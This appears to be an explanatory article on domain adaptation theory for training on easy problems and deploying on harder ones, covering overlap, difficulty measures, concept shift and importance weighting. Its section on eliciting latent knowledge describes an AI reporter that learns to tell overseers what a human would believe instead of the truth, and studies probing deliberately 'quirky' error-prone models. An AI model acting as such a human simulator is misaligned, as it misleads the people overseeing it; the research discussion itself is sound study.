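# Domain adaptation theory and shifts in problem difficulty

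## What is a shift in problem difficulty?

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners whose test data come from a different distribution than their training data. A learner is an algorithm that takes examples with their answers and returns a rule for answering new cases. Standard learning theory assumes that the examples and the new cases come from the same source, but in practice they often do not. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from a person's office mail and then runs on their private mail. It is likely to flag many harmless messages there because the senders and contents are different, even though the meaning of "spam" is the same.

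A shift in problem difficulty is a distribution shift in which the test problems are harder than the training problems. It arises when people train a model on problems they can answer reliably and then use it on problems they can't.

### Why train on easy problems only

Writing the answers that a model learns from is slow, expensive and error-prone when the problems are hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates as high as 40% on some specialised physics problems among people who hold a doctorate or are studying for one, even though the problems have objectively correct answers. A model trained on such answers would learn the errors along with the physics. High-school physics problems don't have this defect, and there are more of them.

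*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses research tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement makes systematic errors. Training directly on human feedback does not help with these tasks, because approval does not indicate correctness. The paper describes two alternatives. Developers can improve the feedback, for instance by splitting the task into parts that people can check, or they can train on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on the model to generalise. If they choose the second option, they have to predict how the model will generalise, because nobody can score it on the hard task itself. Domain adaptation theory would ideally provide such predictions.

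### Notation

Let $x$ be a problem. The labelled training problems come from an easy distribution $P$, and the problems on which people will use the model come from a hard distribution $Q$. The literature usually calls these the source domain and the target domain. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) reserves the term domain adaptation for the case where the possible inputs and answers stay the same and only the probabilities change, which is the case here.

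The true rule $f$ gives the correct answer $f(x)$ to a problem $x$, and the supervisor's rule $g$ gives the answer $g(x)$ that the supervisor would write down. On easy problems $g$ and $f$ agree or nearly agree, which is what makes easy problems useful. On hard problems they can differ, and in the physics case above they differ on up to 40% of the problems.

The learner chooses its own rule $h$ from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a set of candidate rules that is fixed before any data arrive. The class might contain all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points, or every function that a neural network of a given design can compute. The error rates of a rule on easy and on hard problems are

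$$R_P(h) = \Pr_{x \sim P}[h(x) \neq f(x)], \qquad R_Q(h) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x)].$$

Both $R_P$ and $R_Q$ measure how often $h$ disagrees with the true rule $f$, not with the supervisor. Replacing $f$ with a second rule $h'$ in the same formulas gives the share of problems on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree, and much of the theory relies on this quantity. The learner receives a finite sample of labelled easy problems and aims for a small $R_Q$. It can estimate $R_P$ by holding back some of the labelled problems and testing itself on them, but it cannot check $R_Q$ this way because it lacks the correct answers to the hard problems.

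### New problems and problems that training could never produce

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability, or positive density if the inputs are continuous. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that a model may fit its training data on five-digit addition perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers. The 90,000 five-digit numbers form 8.1 billion ordered pairs, and a training set of a million sums covers roughly one pair in 8,000, so almost every five-digit sum the model is given after training is new. These new sums are still in the support of the training distribution. Six-digit sums are outside it, so no sample from that distribution will contain one, however large the sample is.

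*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls the first situation out-of-sample and the second out-of-support. It uses "extrapolation" only for the second, meaning prediction on inputs outside the support of the training distribution. In everyday speech the word covers any prediction beyond the examples at hand, which would make nearly all learning extrapolation.

Overlap is the condition that every problem that can occur under $Q$ can also occur under $P$. It can be quantified with the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the two distributions. The ratio is how many times more likely a problem is under $Q$ than under $P$. Suppose problems are points on a line and $P$ is uniform from 0 to 1. If $Q$ is uniform from 0.8 to 1, its density there is 5 and the training density is 1, so the ratio is 5. About a fifth of the training problems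 fall in that interval, so the learner has some relevant data. If $Q$ is instead uniform from 0.8 to 1.2, the ratio is 2.5 between 0.8 and 1 and infinite above 1, and half of the test problems are of a kind that never occurs in training.

Netanyahu and colleagues distinguish cases by whether the ratio has a finite upper bound, which makes rigorous guarantees for the test distribution possible. The problem is harder without a bound, and in the extreme case some inputs have positive probability in testing and zero probability in training. Much of the theory assumes the bound. *Engression* (2023) points out that a bounded ratio places the test support inside the training support, so the assumption rules out extrapolation. Without the bound or another assumption in its place, the problem has no determinate solution, because any answers outside the training support are consistent with the training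 examples. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) therefore calls extrapolation ill-posed unless one assumes some relation between the source and the target.

### What makes a problem hard

A difficulty shift is a change from $P$ to $Q$ in which the test problems are harder by some stated measure. The measure has to be stated because there are many possible ones (Hase and colleagues use seven), and they do not all rank problems the same way.

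Some measures of difficulty are properties of the problem, whoever tries to solve it. One is the number of reasoning steps in a worked solution. For a set of grade-school math word problems, Hase and colleagues count two or three steps as easy and six to eleven as hard, and they leave out the problems in between. Another is length, counted as words in the question or characters in the answer, on the theory that longer questions bring in more premises. The addition example uses length, which has the advantage of requiring no one's judgment.

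Other measures are based on what people find hard: the school grade at which pupils can usually answer the question, an expert's rating on a three-point scale, or the kind of thinking required, from recalling a fact to evaluating an argument. Hase and colleagues treat American school science questions from grades 3 to 5 as easy and those from grade 8 as hard.

A third approach measures difficulty using the models themselves. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) describe two older measures: how often a model gets an example right when the example was absent from its training set, and how early in training the model's answer becomes correct for good. They add their own measure, the number of layers an input must pass through before the network's final prediction is effectively settled. They also object to any single scale of difficulty,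 since one number cannot separate difficulty caused by ambiguity from difficulty caused by a wrong label.

Educational testing offers a measure that treats the difficulty of questions and the ability of those who answer them together. Item response theory is the statistical study of how test takers respond to test questions, and its simplest model goes back to Georg Rasch in 1960. Each test taker $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$, and

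$$\Pr[\text{test taker } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

Only the difference between ability and difficulty counts. When the two are equal the chance of a correct answer is one half, which gives the difficulty parameter its plain meaning: as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, it is the ability at which a test taker gets the question right half the time. A model of ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance on one of difficulty 1, and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. For a model of ability 3 the same three chances are 98%, 88% and 50%. (Some authors write the formula with easiness in place of difficulty, and the sign of $\beta$ is then the reverse.)

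Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, apply the formula to language models instead of pupils. They collected published results for six sets of benchmark questions, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per set, estimated each question's difficulty, and sorted each set into ten equal-sized bins from easiest to hardest. These difficulties are relative to the models tested, so a later generation of models could reorder the questions. The Rasch formula also makes the strong simplification that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model, though two models with equal overall scores may be good at different things. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term to the formula for such differences.

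The choice among these measures can determine whether $P$ and $Q$ overlap. Suppose we train on science questions from grades 3 to 5 and test on questions from grade 8. The two sets do not overlap in grade, but they may cover much the same range on the Rasch scale when difficulties are estimated from models' answers. A question that is hard for a thirteen-year-old may be easy for a language model, and language models can fail at tasks that people find trivial, such as counting. A test that seemed to require extrapolation may therefore stay inside the training range. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures correlate only weakly with Rasch difficulty, and they suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer from easy to hard problems partly for this reason.

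Overlap in difficulty is weaker than overlap in support. The support of $P$ is a set of whole problems, and a chemistry question and a law question of equal difficulty may have nothing else in common. Conversely, problems that are disjoint under one description may overlap under another. For example, no grade-8 question appears word for word in a training set of questions for younger pupils, but the features a model extracts from the text may place it among them. The theory takes the description $x$ as given, so any conclusion about support holds only for that description.

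### A threshold on a line

As a simple example of these definitions, let a problem be a number $x$ between 0 and 2, with larger numbers for harder problems. The easy distribution $P$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the hard distribution $Q$ is uniform on $(1,2]$. Their supports are disjoint, so the density ratio is infinite at every hard problem.

The correct answer to each problem is 0 for every $x$ up to some threshold $t$ and 1 for every $x$ above it. Kouw and Loog introduce classification with a rule of the same form, which predicts heart disease for patients whose cholesterol is above a certain level. The learner is given the form of the true rule but not its threshold, so its hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ contains one rule $h_t$ for each $t$ from 0 to 2. The supervisor labels every easy problem correctly. In one possible world the true threshold is 0.5, and in another it is 1.5.

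In the first world, the labelled easy problems include both answers. Suppose the largest problem with answer 0 is at 0.48 and the smallest with answer 1 is at 0.53. The threshold must lie between them. The learner cannot place it exactly, so it may misclassify up to 5% of the easy problems. But every rule with a threshold in that gap assigns the answer 1 to every problem above 1, as the true rule does. Since the hard problems all lie above 1, $R_Q$ is exactly zero, even though the learner trained on no hard problems.

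In the second world every easy problem has the answer 0, so any threshold from 1 to 2 gives $R_P = 0$. These thresholds can give very different answers on the hard problems. A learner that chooses $t = 1$ answers 1 on all of them and is wrong from 1 to 1.5, so $R_Q = 0.5$. A learner that chooses $t = 2$ answers 0 on all of them and is wrong above 1.5, so again $R_Q = 0.5$. Ten thousand more easy problems would not help the learner locate the threshold, because their answers would all be 0. It might guess 1.5 and be right, but nothing in its data favours that guess over any other threshold from 1 to 2.

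$P$, $Q$ and $\mathcal{H}$ are the same in both worlds, so the lack of overlap alone cannot explain the different outcomes. According to Yang and colleagues, success depends on whether the training support includes the distinctions that determine the test error. The candidates that the easy data does not rule out differ from one another only on easy problems when the threshold is 0.5, and only on hard problems when it is 1.5.

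The success in the first world also depends as much on the hypothesis class as on the data. If the class had allowed a second switch, it would have contained a rule that answers 1 between 0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere. That rule is wrong on half of the hard problems, but no amount of easy data would have ruled it out, because it matches the true rule on every easy problem.

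## When problems get harder, do only the inputs change, or the labels too?

A distribution over labelled problems fixes two things: how often each problem turns up, and which label goes with it. In symbols, the joint distribution of a problem $x$ and its label $y$ factors into

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x), \qquad Q(x,y) = Q(x)\,Q(y \mid x).$$

Moving from easy to hard problems can change the distribution of inputs, how labels depend on inputs, or both. If only the input distribution changes, everything the learner picked up about easy problems remains true, though it may not be enough for hard ones. If the relationship between inputs and labels changes, some of what it learned becomes false.

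*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) sets out the usual taxonomy, which comes from Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Under prior probability shift, the mix of answers changes but the problems with a given answer are distributed as before, as in an exam where "none of the above" is suddenly right more often. Under concept shift in the strict sense, the label probabilities for a given input change but the distribution of inputs doesn't, or the problems behind each answer change but the mix of answers doesn't. All other shifts go into a residual class. A harder test that also changed the label probabilities would usually belong there, because its inputs have changed too. Many authors therefore use "concept shift" for any change in $P(y \mid x)$, whatever happens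 to the inputs. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) does so, and this wider sense is the useful one here.

### Correct labels and a fixed rule

For problems with objective answers, such as whether 143 is prime, the true rule $f$ assigns each problem one answer, which is the same in training and in use. If the supervisor labels every easy problem correctly and users want correct answers to the hard ones, then $P(y \mid x)$ and $Q(y \mid x)$ both put all their probability on $f(x)$. Only the inputs change, so this is pure covariate shift. Both worlds in the threshold-on-a-line example were also pure covariate shift.

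Where $P$ and $Q$ overlap, covariate shift is a strong assumption, because whatever the learner finds out about a problem in training still holds when the same problem comes up in use. Without overlap, it places almost no constraint on the labels, because it only requires $P$ and $Q$ to have the same label probabilities on problems that both can produce, and there are none. A true threshold of 0.5 satisfies it, as does 1.5 or any other rule for the hard problems. The assumption still implies that a single rule is right on both easy and hard problems, which is useful but doesn't help the learner find that rule.

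### A supervisor who is right only on easy problems

Suppose a supervisor labels a number "prime" if it is 2, 3, 5 or 7, or if none of those four divides it. This method is always right from 2 to 120, because every composite number below 121 has a prime factor of 7 or less. The first number it mislabels is 121, which is 11 × 11.

| Number | Factors | True rule $f$ | Supervisor's rule $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
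| 51 | 3 × 17 | composite | composite |
| 91 | 7 × 13 | composite | composite |
| 97 | none | prime | prime |
| 127 | none | prime | prime |
| 143 | 11 × 13 | composite | prime |
| 221 | 13 × 17 | composite | prime |
| 231 | 3 × 7 × 11 | composite | composite |

Let $P$ be uniform on the numbers from 2 to 120 and $Q$ uniform on those from 121 to 500. Both rules make no errors on the easy numbers. On the 380 hard numbers, $f$ is always right by definition and $g$ is wrong on 23, so $R_Q(g)$ is about 6%. That average understates how often the supervisor's "prime" labels are wrong, because all 23 mistakes fall among the 88 hard numbers that $g$ labels prime, and more than a quarter of those are composite.

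A learner that trains on all 119 easy numbers cannot tell whether $f$ or $g$ produced the labels, because the joint distribution of easy numbers and labels is the same under both rules. Moving from easy to hard numbers is a covariate shift whether the hard numbers carry the true labels or the supervisor's. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) state the general principle that test labels are not identifiable if two rules predict differently on the test inputs but both agree with the labelled training distribution, the distribution of test inputs and every assumption made.

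The best-known version of this problem in AI safety is whether a model will report the truth or what a human would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. A second part, the reporter, can read the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, so nobody can label them reliably. The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on simple scenes, where a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in the complicated ones.

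Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator infers what happened from the predictor's state and puts it in human terms, which corresponds to $f$. The human simulator infers what a person watching the video would conclude, which corresponds to $g$. Their answers are identical on the simple scenes, so they have the same training loss, and it isn't obvious which of them gradient descent (the standard procedure for fitting a neural network) would find. One reason to expect the direct translator is that the predictor must already represent some of what is going on, and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But the labels came from a person who watched a video, so the human simulator more literally describes how they arose. The report uses a worst-case standard, under which one plausible failure scenario is enough to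 reject a training strategy. Its argument shows that the human simulator could be learned, but not how likely that is.

A learner that minimises its training error will pick the supervisor's rule over the true rule as soon as the supervisor makes systematic mistakes on easy problems. Suppose the supervisor forgets to try dividing by 7 when labelling prime numbers. Then 49, 77, 91 and 119 get the label "prime", so the supervisor's rule fits all 119 labels and the true rule misses four. Christiano and colleagues likewise argue that any human mistake in the training labels favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

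Some early evidence on likelihood comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. They fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and checked whether the probes followed the truth or the model's false output. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. So a rule fitted on easier questions can track $f$ on harder ones with moderate losses. However, the researchers trained in these errors on purpose and a keyword switched them on, whereas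 a supervisor's errors on hard problems arise without any such signal.

### Inputs that leave out what matters

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to that report, compares two scenes that produce the same video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator's answer in both cases is that the diamond is there. The direct translator distinguishes the scenes, but only because it has access to more than the video. Any rule that uses only the video must give both scenes the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them.

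Something similar happens with simple word problems about two children. "Ben has 5 marbles and Ann has 3 more than Ben. How many does Ann have?" calls for addition. "Ann has 8 marbles, 3 more than Ben. How many does Ben have?" calls for subtraction, although it also contains the word "more". Call the first kind plain and the second kind turned. Two features, the comparing word and whether the problem is turned, together determine the operation. Suppose turned problems make up 10% of the easy distribution and 80% of the hard one.

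| Comparing word | Form | Correct operation | Share under $P$ | Share under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more | plain | add | 45% | 10% |
| more | turned | subtract | 5% | 40% |
| fewer | plain | subtract | 45% | 10% |
| fewer | turned | add | 5% | 40% |

A learner that sees both features faces covariate shift with overlap. The density ratio is at most 8, so every kind of hard problem occurs among the easy ones, and the learner can get all of them right. Suppose instead that the learner uses only the comparing word. "More" means addition 90% of the time under $P$ but only 20% of the time under $Q$. The best rule the learner can form on easy problems is to add for "more" and subtract for "fewer", which is right on 90% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones.

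Nothing about the true rule changed here. Johansson and colleagues give the reason in general form. Let $z = \phi(x)$ be a summary of the full input. The label probability given the summary is a weighted average over all the inputs that share it, which for a finite set of problems reads

$$Q(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} P(y \mid x)\,Q(x)}{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} Q(x)}.$$

The weights come from the input distribution, so the average generally changes when the inputs shift. In the marble problems, "more" occurs in half of the problems under both distributions. The summary therefore has the same distribution in both cases, and only its relationship to the labels changes, which is concept shift even in the strict sense.

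The loss would be invisible if $P$ contained no turned problems, because the comparing word would then predict every easy answer. Johansson and colleagues give an example with this structure. The inputs are points in a square centred on zero, with label 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The training points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the test points fill the other two. Either coordinate alone predicts every training label, and each has the same distribution in training and test. But a rule that uses only the first coordinate gets every test point wrong, while one that uses the second gets them all right.

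Johansson and colleagues required a summary of the input to be invertible, meaning that the full input can be recovered from it. Tasche proves that a weaker condition is enough when $P$ and $Q$ overlap: a summary preserves covariate shift if and only if it is statistically sufficient under $P$, meaning that once the summary is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Even mild compression can violate this condition. In one of Tasche's examples, the input is a single number, the training inputs are a mixture of two bell curves, and the summary records only whether the number exceeds a cut-off. Covariate shift is lost wherever he puts the cut-off.

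The overlap condition is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to difficulty shifts. When $P$ contains only plain problems, the comparing word is sufficient under $P$, so it would pass a check on easy data. It still fails on the hard problems, and the theorem does not apply to them. Methods that look for summaries under which $P$ and $Q$ look alike face the same danger, which is best discussed with the divergence bounds that motivate them.

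Sometimes the missing feature is not in the data at all. Reddy and colleagues trace most distribution shifts to an unobserved variable $U$ whose frequencies differ between settings. If $U$ influences only the inputs, and the inputs determine the labels, the result is covariate shift. If $U$ influences both, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, u),$$

and this can change whenever the frequency of $U$ does, even if $P(y \mid x,u)$ is the same everywhere. In their illustration $y$ rises with $x$ within every setting, and a linear model fitted to the pooled data finds that it falls. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, use a hidden variable of this kind to model the training of a strong model on a weaker one's labels. Reddy and colleagues also show that extra inputs can help when they carry information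 about $U$, which speaks for giving a learner fuller descriptions of problems rather than tidier ones. In the marble problems $U$ is the turned form, and it can be read off the text. A medical question that omits the patient's history has a $U$ that no reader can recover.

### Measuring a change of labels when no problem occurs twice

If the same problems occur under $P$ and $Q$, anyone with labels from both can check for concept shift by comparing how often each problem gets each label. Without shared problems this comparison is impossible, and Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the difficulty is not only a lack of data. The conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ is defined only through its averages over regions that $P$ can reach. If a region $Z$ has probability zero under $P$ and positive probability under $Q$, we can set $P(y \mid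 x)$ on $Z$ to any constant $c$ between 0 and 1 and still have a valid conditional probability for $P$, since the change affects no average under $P$. But $Z$ contributes $c\,Q(Z)$ to the average under $Q$, so that average depends on the choice of $c$ and has no definite value.

This undermines an earlier bound by Zhao and colleagues from 2019, which adds up the training error, a distance between the input distributions and the average gap $|f_P(x) - f_Q(x)|$ between the labelling rules of the two domains. In the prime number example, $f_P$ is known only from 2 to 120. The average gap on the hard numbers is zero if we extend $f_P$ by the true rule, 6% if we use the supervisor's rule, and 100% if we use the opposite of the true rule. We can say which extension is right if we assume there is a true rule for all numbers, but that is an assumption about arithmetic that the distribution $P$ does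 not contain.

Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing different inputs. They first proposed this in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025). Their tool is optimal transport, which matches the probability mass of $P$ with that of $Q$ so that the matched problems lie as close together as possible. A matching, or coupling, $\gamma$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(x, x')$ of an easy and a hard problem. With a distance $\rho$ between problems, they define the covariate shift as

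$$S_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\gamma} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \gamma}\,[\rho(x,x')] + \beta\, H(\gamma \mid P \otimes Q) \Big\},$$

where $H$ is the relative entropy between the matching and a purely random pairing. The weight $\beta$ is small and positive, and it guarantees that there is only one best matching, $\gamma^*$. Concept shift is then the average difference between the labels of matched problems:

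$$S_{\text{cpt}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \gamma^*}\big[\,W_1\big(P(y \mid x),\, Q(y \mid x')\big)\big].$$

Here $W_1$ is the transport distance between two label distributions. For fixed yes-or-no answers, it is 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they differ. The 2025 paper calls this quantity the total pair shift and develops it from a point shift, which compares labels at one shared input and fails when the supports differ. In 2026 it became the $\gamma^*$-concept shift. The definition doesn't use $P(y \mid x)$ outside the support of $P$, or $Q(y \mid x)$ outside the support of $Q$, so it is well defined even when the supports are disjoint.

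The bound that follows is the same in both papers. Writing $R_P$ and $R_Q$ for expected losses,

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{cpt}}.$$

The constants are Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast a function can change. $L_h$ limits how much the learner's output can change per unit of distance between inputs, and $L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ limit how fast the loss can change with the true label and the prediction, respectively. For the absolute error, $L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ are both 1. The bound places no other restriction on the hypothesis class, and it covers regression and noisy labels as well as classification.

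Estimating these quantities takes labelled samples from both $P$ and $Q$. The label term is an average of the differences between easy and hard labels, weighted by the matching between the two samples. The input term needs a correction because even two samples from the same high-dimensional distribution look far apart. With a small $\beta$, this bias shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions, so halving it with 20 features takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for it by splitting each sample in two and subtracting the distance between its halves. Their guarantees for the label term assume that label probabilities vary smoothly with the input.

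### Do these assumptions suit difficulty?

The threshold on a line is a fair test of the new definitions because its true rule never changes. Every hard problem lies to the right of every easy one, so the average distance between partners is 1 however we pair them. Since distance doesn't favor any matching, the entropy term selects the random one for every positive $\beta$. $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is then the chance that a random easy problem and a random hard problem have different answers. If the threshold is 0.5, half of the easy answers are 0 and all the hard answers are 1, so $S_{\text{cpt}} = 0.5$. If the threshold is 1.5, all the easy answers are 0 and half of the hard answers are 1, so $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is also 0.5. But a learner that fits a threshold makes no errors on hard problems in the first case, and can easily be wrong on half of them in the second.

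With absolute error, the bound is $R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + L_h + 0.5$. For a threshold of 1.5, the rule that always answers 0 has no easy error and no slope, so the bound is 0.5, exactly its true hard error. For a threshold of 0.5, the bound is useless. A sharp step has no finite $L_h$, and a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has $L_h = 10$, although the error cannot exceed 1. Flattening the ramp lowers $L_h$ but raises the easy error, and no rule brings the bound below 1. Success was possible with the threshold of 0.5 because the true rule was known to switch only once. The bound cannot take this into account, because it uses nothing about the hypothesis class except a slope.

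The need for labelled hard problems is a more practical obstacle. A supervisor who could label them correctly would have less reason to train on easy problems alone, and one who cannot will supply $g$ instead. In the prime-number example, where the matching is again random, $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is 0.34 with true hard labels and 0.37 with the supervisor's. Most of each value comes from pairing numbers at random when both ranges mix primes with composites. If the hard range had the same 25% share of primes as the easy one, $S_{\text{cpt}}$ would be about 0.38. It therefore gives little information about whether the hard labels are right, and it is far from zero even when they all are.

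Smoothness is also doubtful for many kinds of problem. The bound is most informative when nearby problems have similar answers, but adding "not" to a question can reverse its answer while barely changing its text. The Alignment Research Center encountered the same objection when Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The answers of the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, barely change between attempts, while the human simulator's flip at the first attempt the camera misses, so the penalty seems to distinguish them. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences, small changes in its state can mean large changes in the world, and the honest reporter's answers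 are the ones that jump. Chen and Xia expect users to measure distances in a model's learned representation instead of in the raw input, which may bring problems with similar answers closer together. However, the representation can lose the feature that determines the answers to hard problems.

One experiment in Chen and Xia's 2026 paper comes close to a difficulty shift. The task is to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure, using data on 9,000 mutated enzymes from 180 families. They trained on the 60 families with the smallest pretraining error and tested on the other 120, which is roughly a move from easy to hard by a model-based measure. The estimated bound was slightly higher than the actual test error, and they attribute the failure to generalise to a large concept shift between families. However, their estimate cannot distinguish a change in the rule from a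 difference between matched enzymes that follow the same rule. It is also computed on 20 numerical features. If those omit something that matters for stability, the relation between features and temperature would differ between families even if the physics were the same.

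## What happens to covariate-shift corrections when hard problems never appear in training?

Chen and Xia's bound requires labels on some hard problems. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, uses labels only from easy problems, but it requires overlap, the condition that a difficulty shift is most likely to break.

### Reweighting the easy problems

Importance weighting multiplies the cost of an error on each easy problem by the problem's density ratio, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. A problem that is three times as common in use as in training counts three times. The justification is a short piece of algebra. Write $\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)]$ for the number that is 1 when the rule $h$ errs on $x$ and 0 when it doesn't. For a finite set of problems,

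$$R_Q(h) = \sum_x q(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)]\big].$$

The last expression is an average over easy problems, so a learner with $n$ labelled easy problems can estimate it by

$$\hat R_w(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq f(x_i)]$$

and choose the rule with the smallest estimate. The derivation relies on covariate shift, because the same $f$ appears throughout. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on covariate shift, write the step out for noisy labels, where the ratio of label probabilities cancels only if those probabilities are the same under $P$ and $Q$. Overlap enters in the middle step, which multiplies and divides by $p(x)$ and makes no sense where $p(x)$ is zero.

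The method goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He weighted each observation's log-likelihood (the log of the probability the model gives to the observed answer) by the density ratio. He had in mind cases such as sample surveys, where respondents differ from the population.

### The price of rare problems

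Suppose we measure difficulty by the number of reasoning steps. Let $P$ give a $k$-step problem a probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, for $k$ from 1 to 10, and let $Q$ be uniform over the ten levels.

| Steps | Share under $P$ | Share under $Q$ | Weight | Weight if $P$ stops at five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
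| 8 | 0.39% | 10% | 26 | no data |
| 10 | 0.10% | 10% | 102 | no data |

Overlap holds here, so the reweighted estimate is right on average, but it is very noisy. A sample of 1,000 easy problems contains about one ten-step problem, and that problem counts as much as 500 one-step problems. In 38% of such samples there is no ten-step problem, so the estimate leaves out a tenth of $Q$.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, identified the quantity that governs this noise, the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$. For one fixed rule $h$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

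$$R_Q(h) \le \hat R_w(h) + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $M$ is the largest weight. With no shift, both $M$ and $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ equal 1. In the example $M$ is 102 and the second moment is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{Q(k)^2}{P(k)} \approx 20.4.$$

For large $n$ the square-root term dominates, and it is as large as it would be with $n/20.4$ problems drawn from $Q$. This is the effective sample size, so 1,000 easy problems are equivalent to about 49 hard ones. With $\delta = 0.05$, the two error terms add up to 0.55 for those 1,000 problems, compared with 0.08 if they had come from $Q$. The second moment grows quickly with problem length, from 20.4 at ten levels to about 5,200 at twenty.

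Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error. If the class contains a rule that is always wrong, then with at least some fixed probability the estimate for some rule in the class is off by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1)/4n}$, which is 7 percentage points in the example. A sharper analysis of the same estimator therefore cannot remove the dependence on the second moment of the weights.

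The effective sample size describes the whole class of rules, and it can mislead about a particular rule. Suppose a rule gets every ten-step problem wrong and all others right, giving it a hard error of 10%. The reweighted estimate of that error from 1,000 easy problems has a standard deviation of about 10 points, the same as an estimate from nine hard problems. For a rule that errs only on one-step problems, the same 1,000 easy problems give as much precision as about 9,000 hard ones. The reweighted estimate is precise about mistakes on short problems but imprecise about mistakes on long ones, which are the ones we worry about under a difficulty shift.

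Weights can also be unbounded, as when $P$ and $Q$ are bell curves with different centres. Cortes and colleagues show that a finite second moment is still enough for learning, although their error bound then shrinks at a rate of $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. For bell curves, the second moment is finite when the standard deviation of the easy problems is more than about 0.71 times that of the hard ones. In a two-dimensional test, the learner succeeded relatively quickly when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. Practitioners often cap the largest weights to reduce noise, but in the same task capping made no difference until it reached the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Grouping weights of similar size and averaging within each group worked better.

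### When the easy problems stop at five steps

If $P$ is cut off at five steps and $Q$ stays the same, half of the hard problems have no counterpart in training. The sum over $P$ leaves them out, and the calculation still runs without a warning. The reweighted average then estimates the share of all hard problems that have at most five steps and that the rule gets wrong. A rule that is always right up to five steps and always wrong beyond that has a reweighted error of zero but an error of 50% on hard problems.

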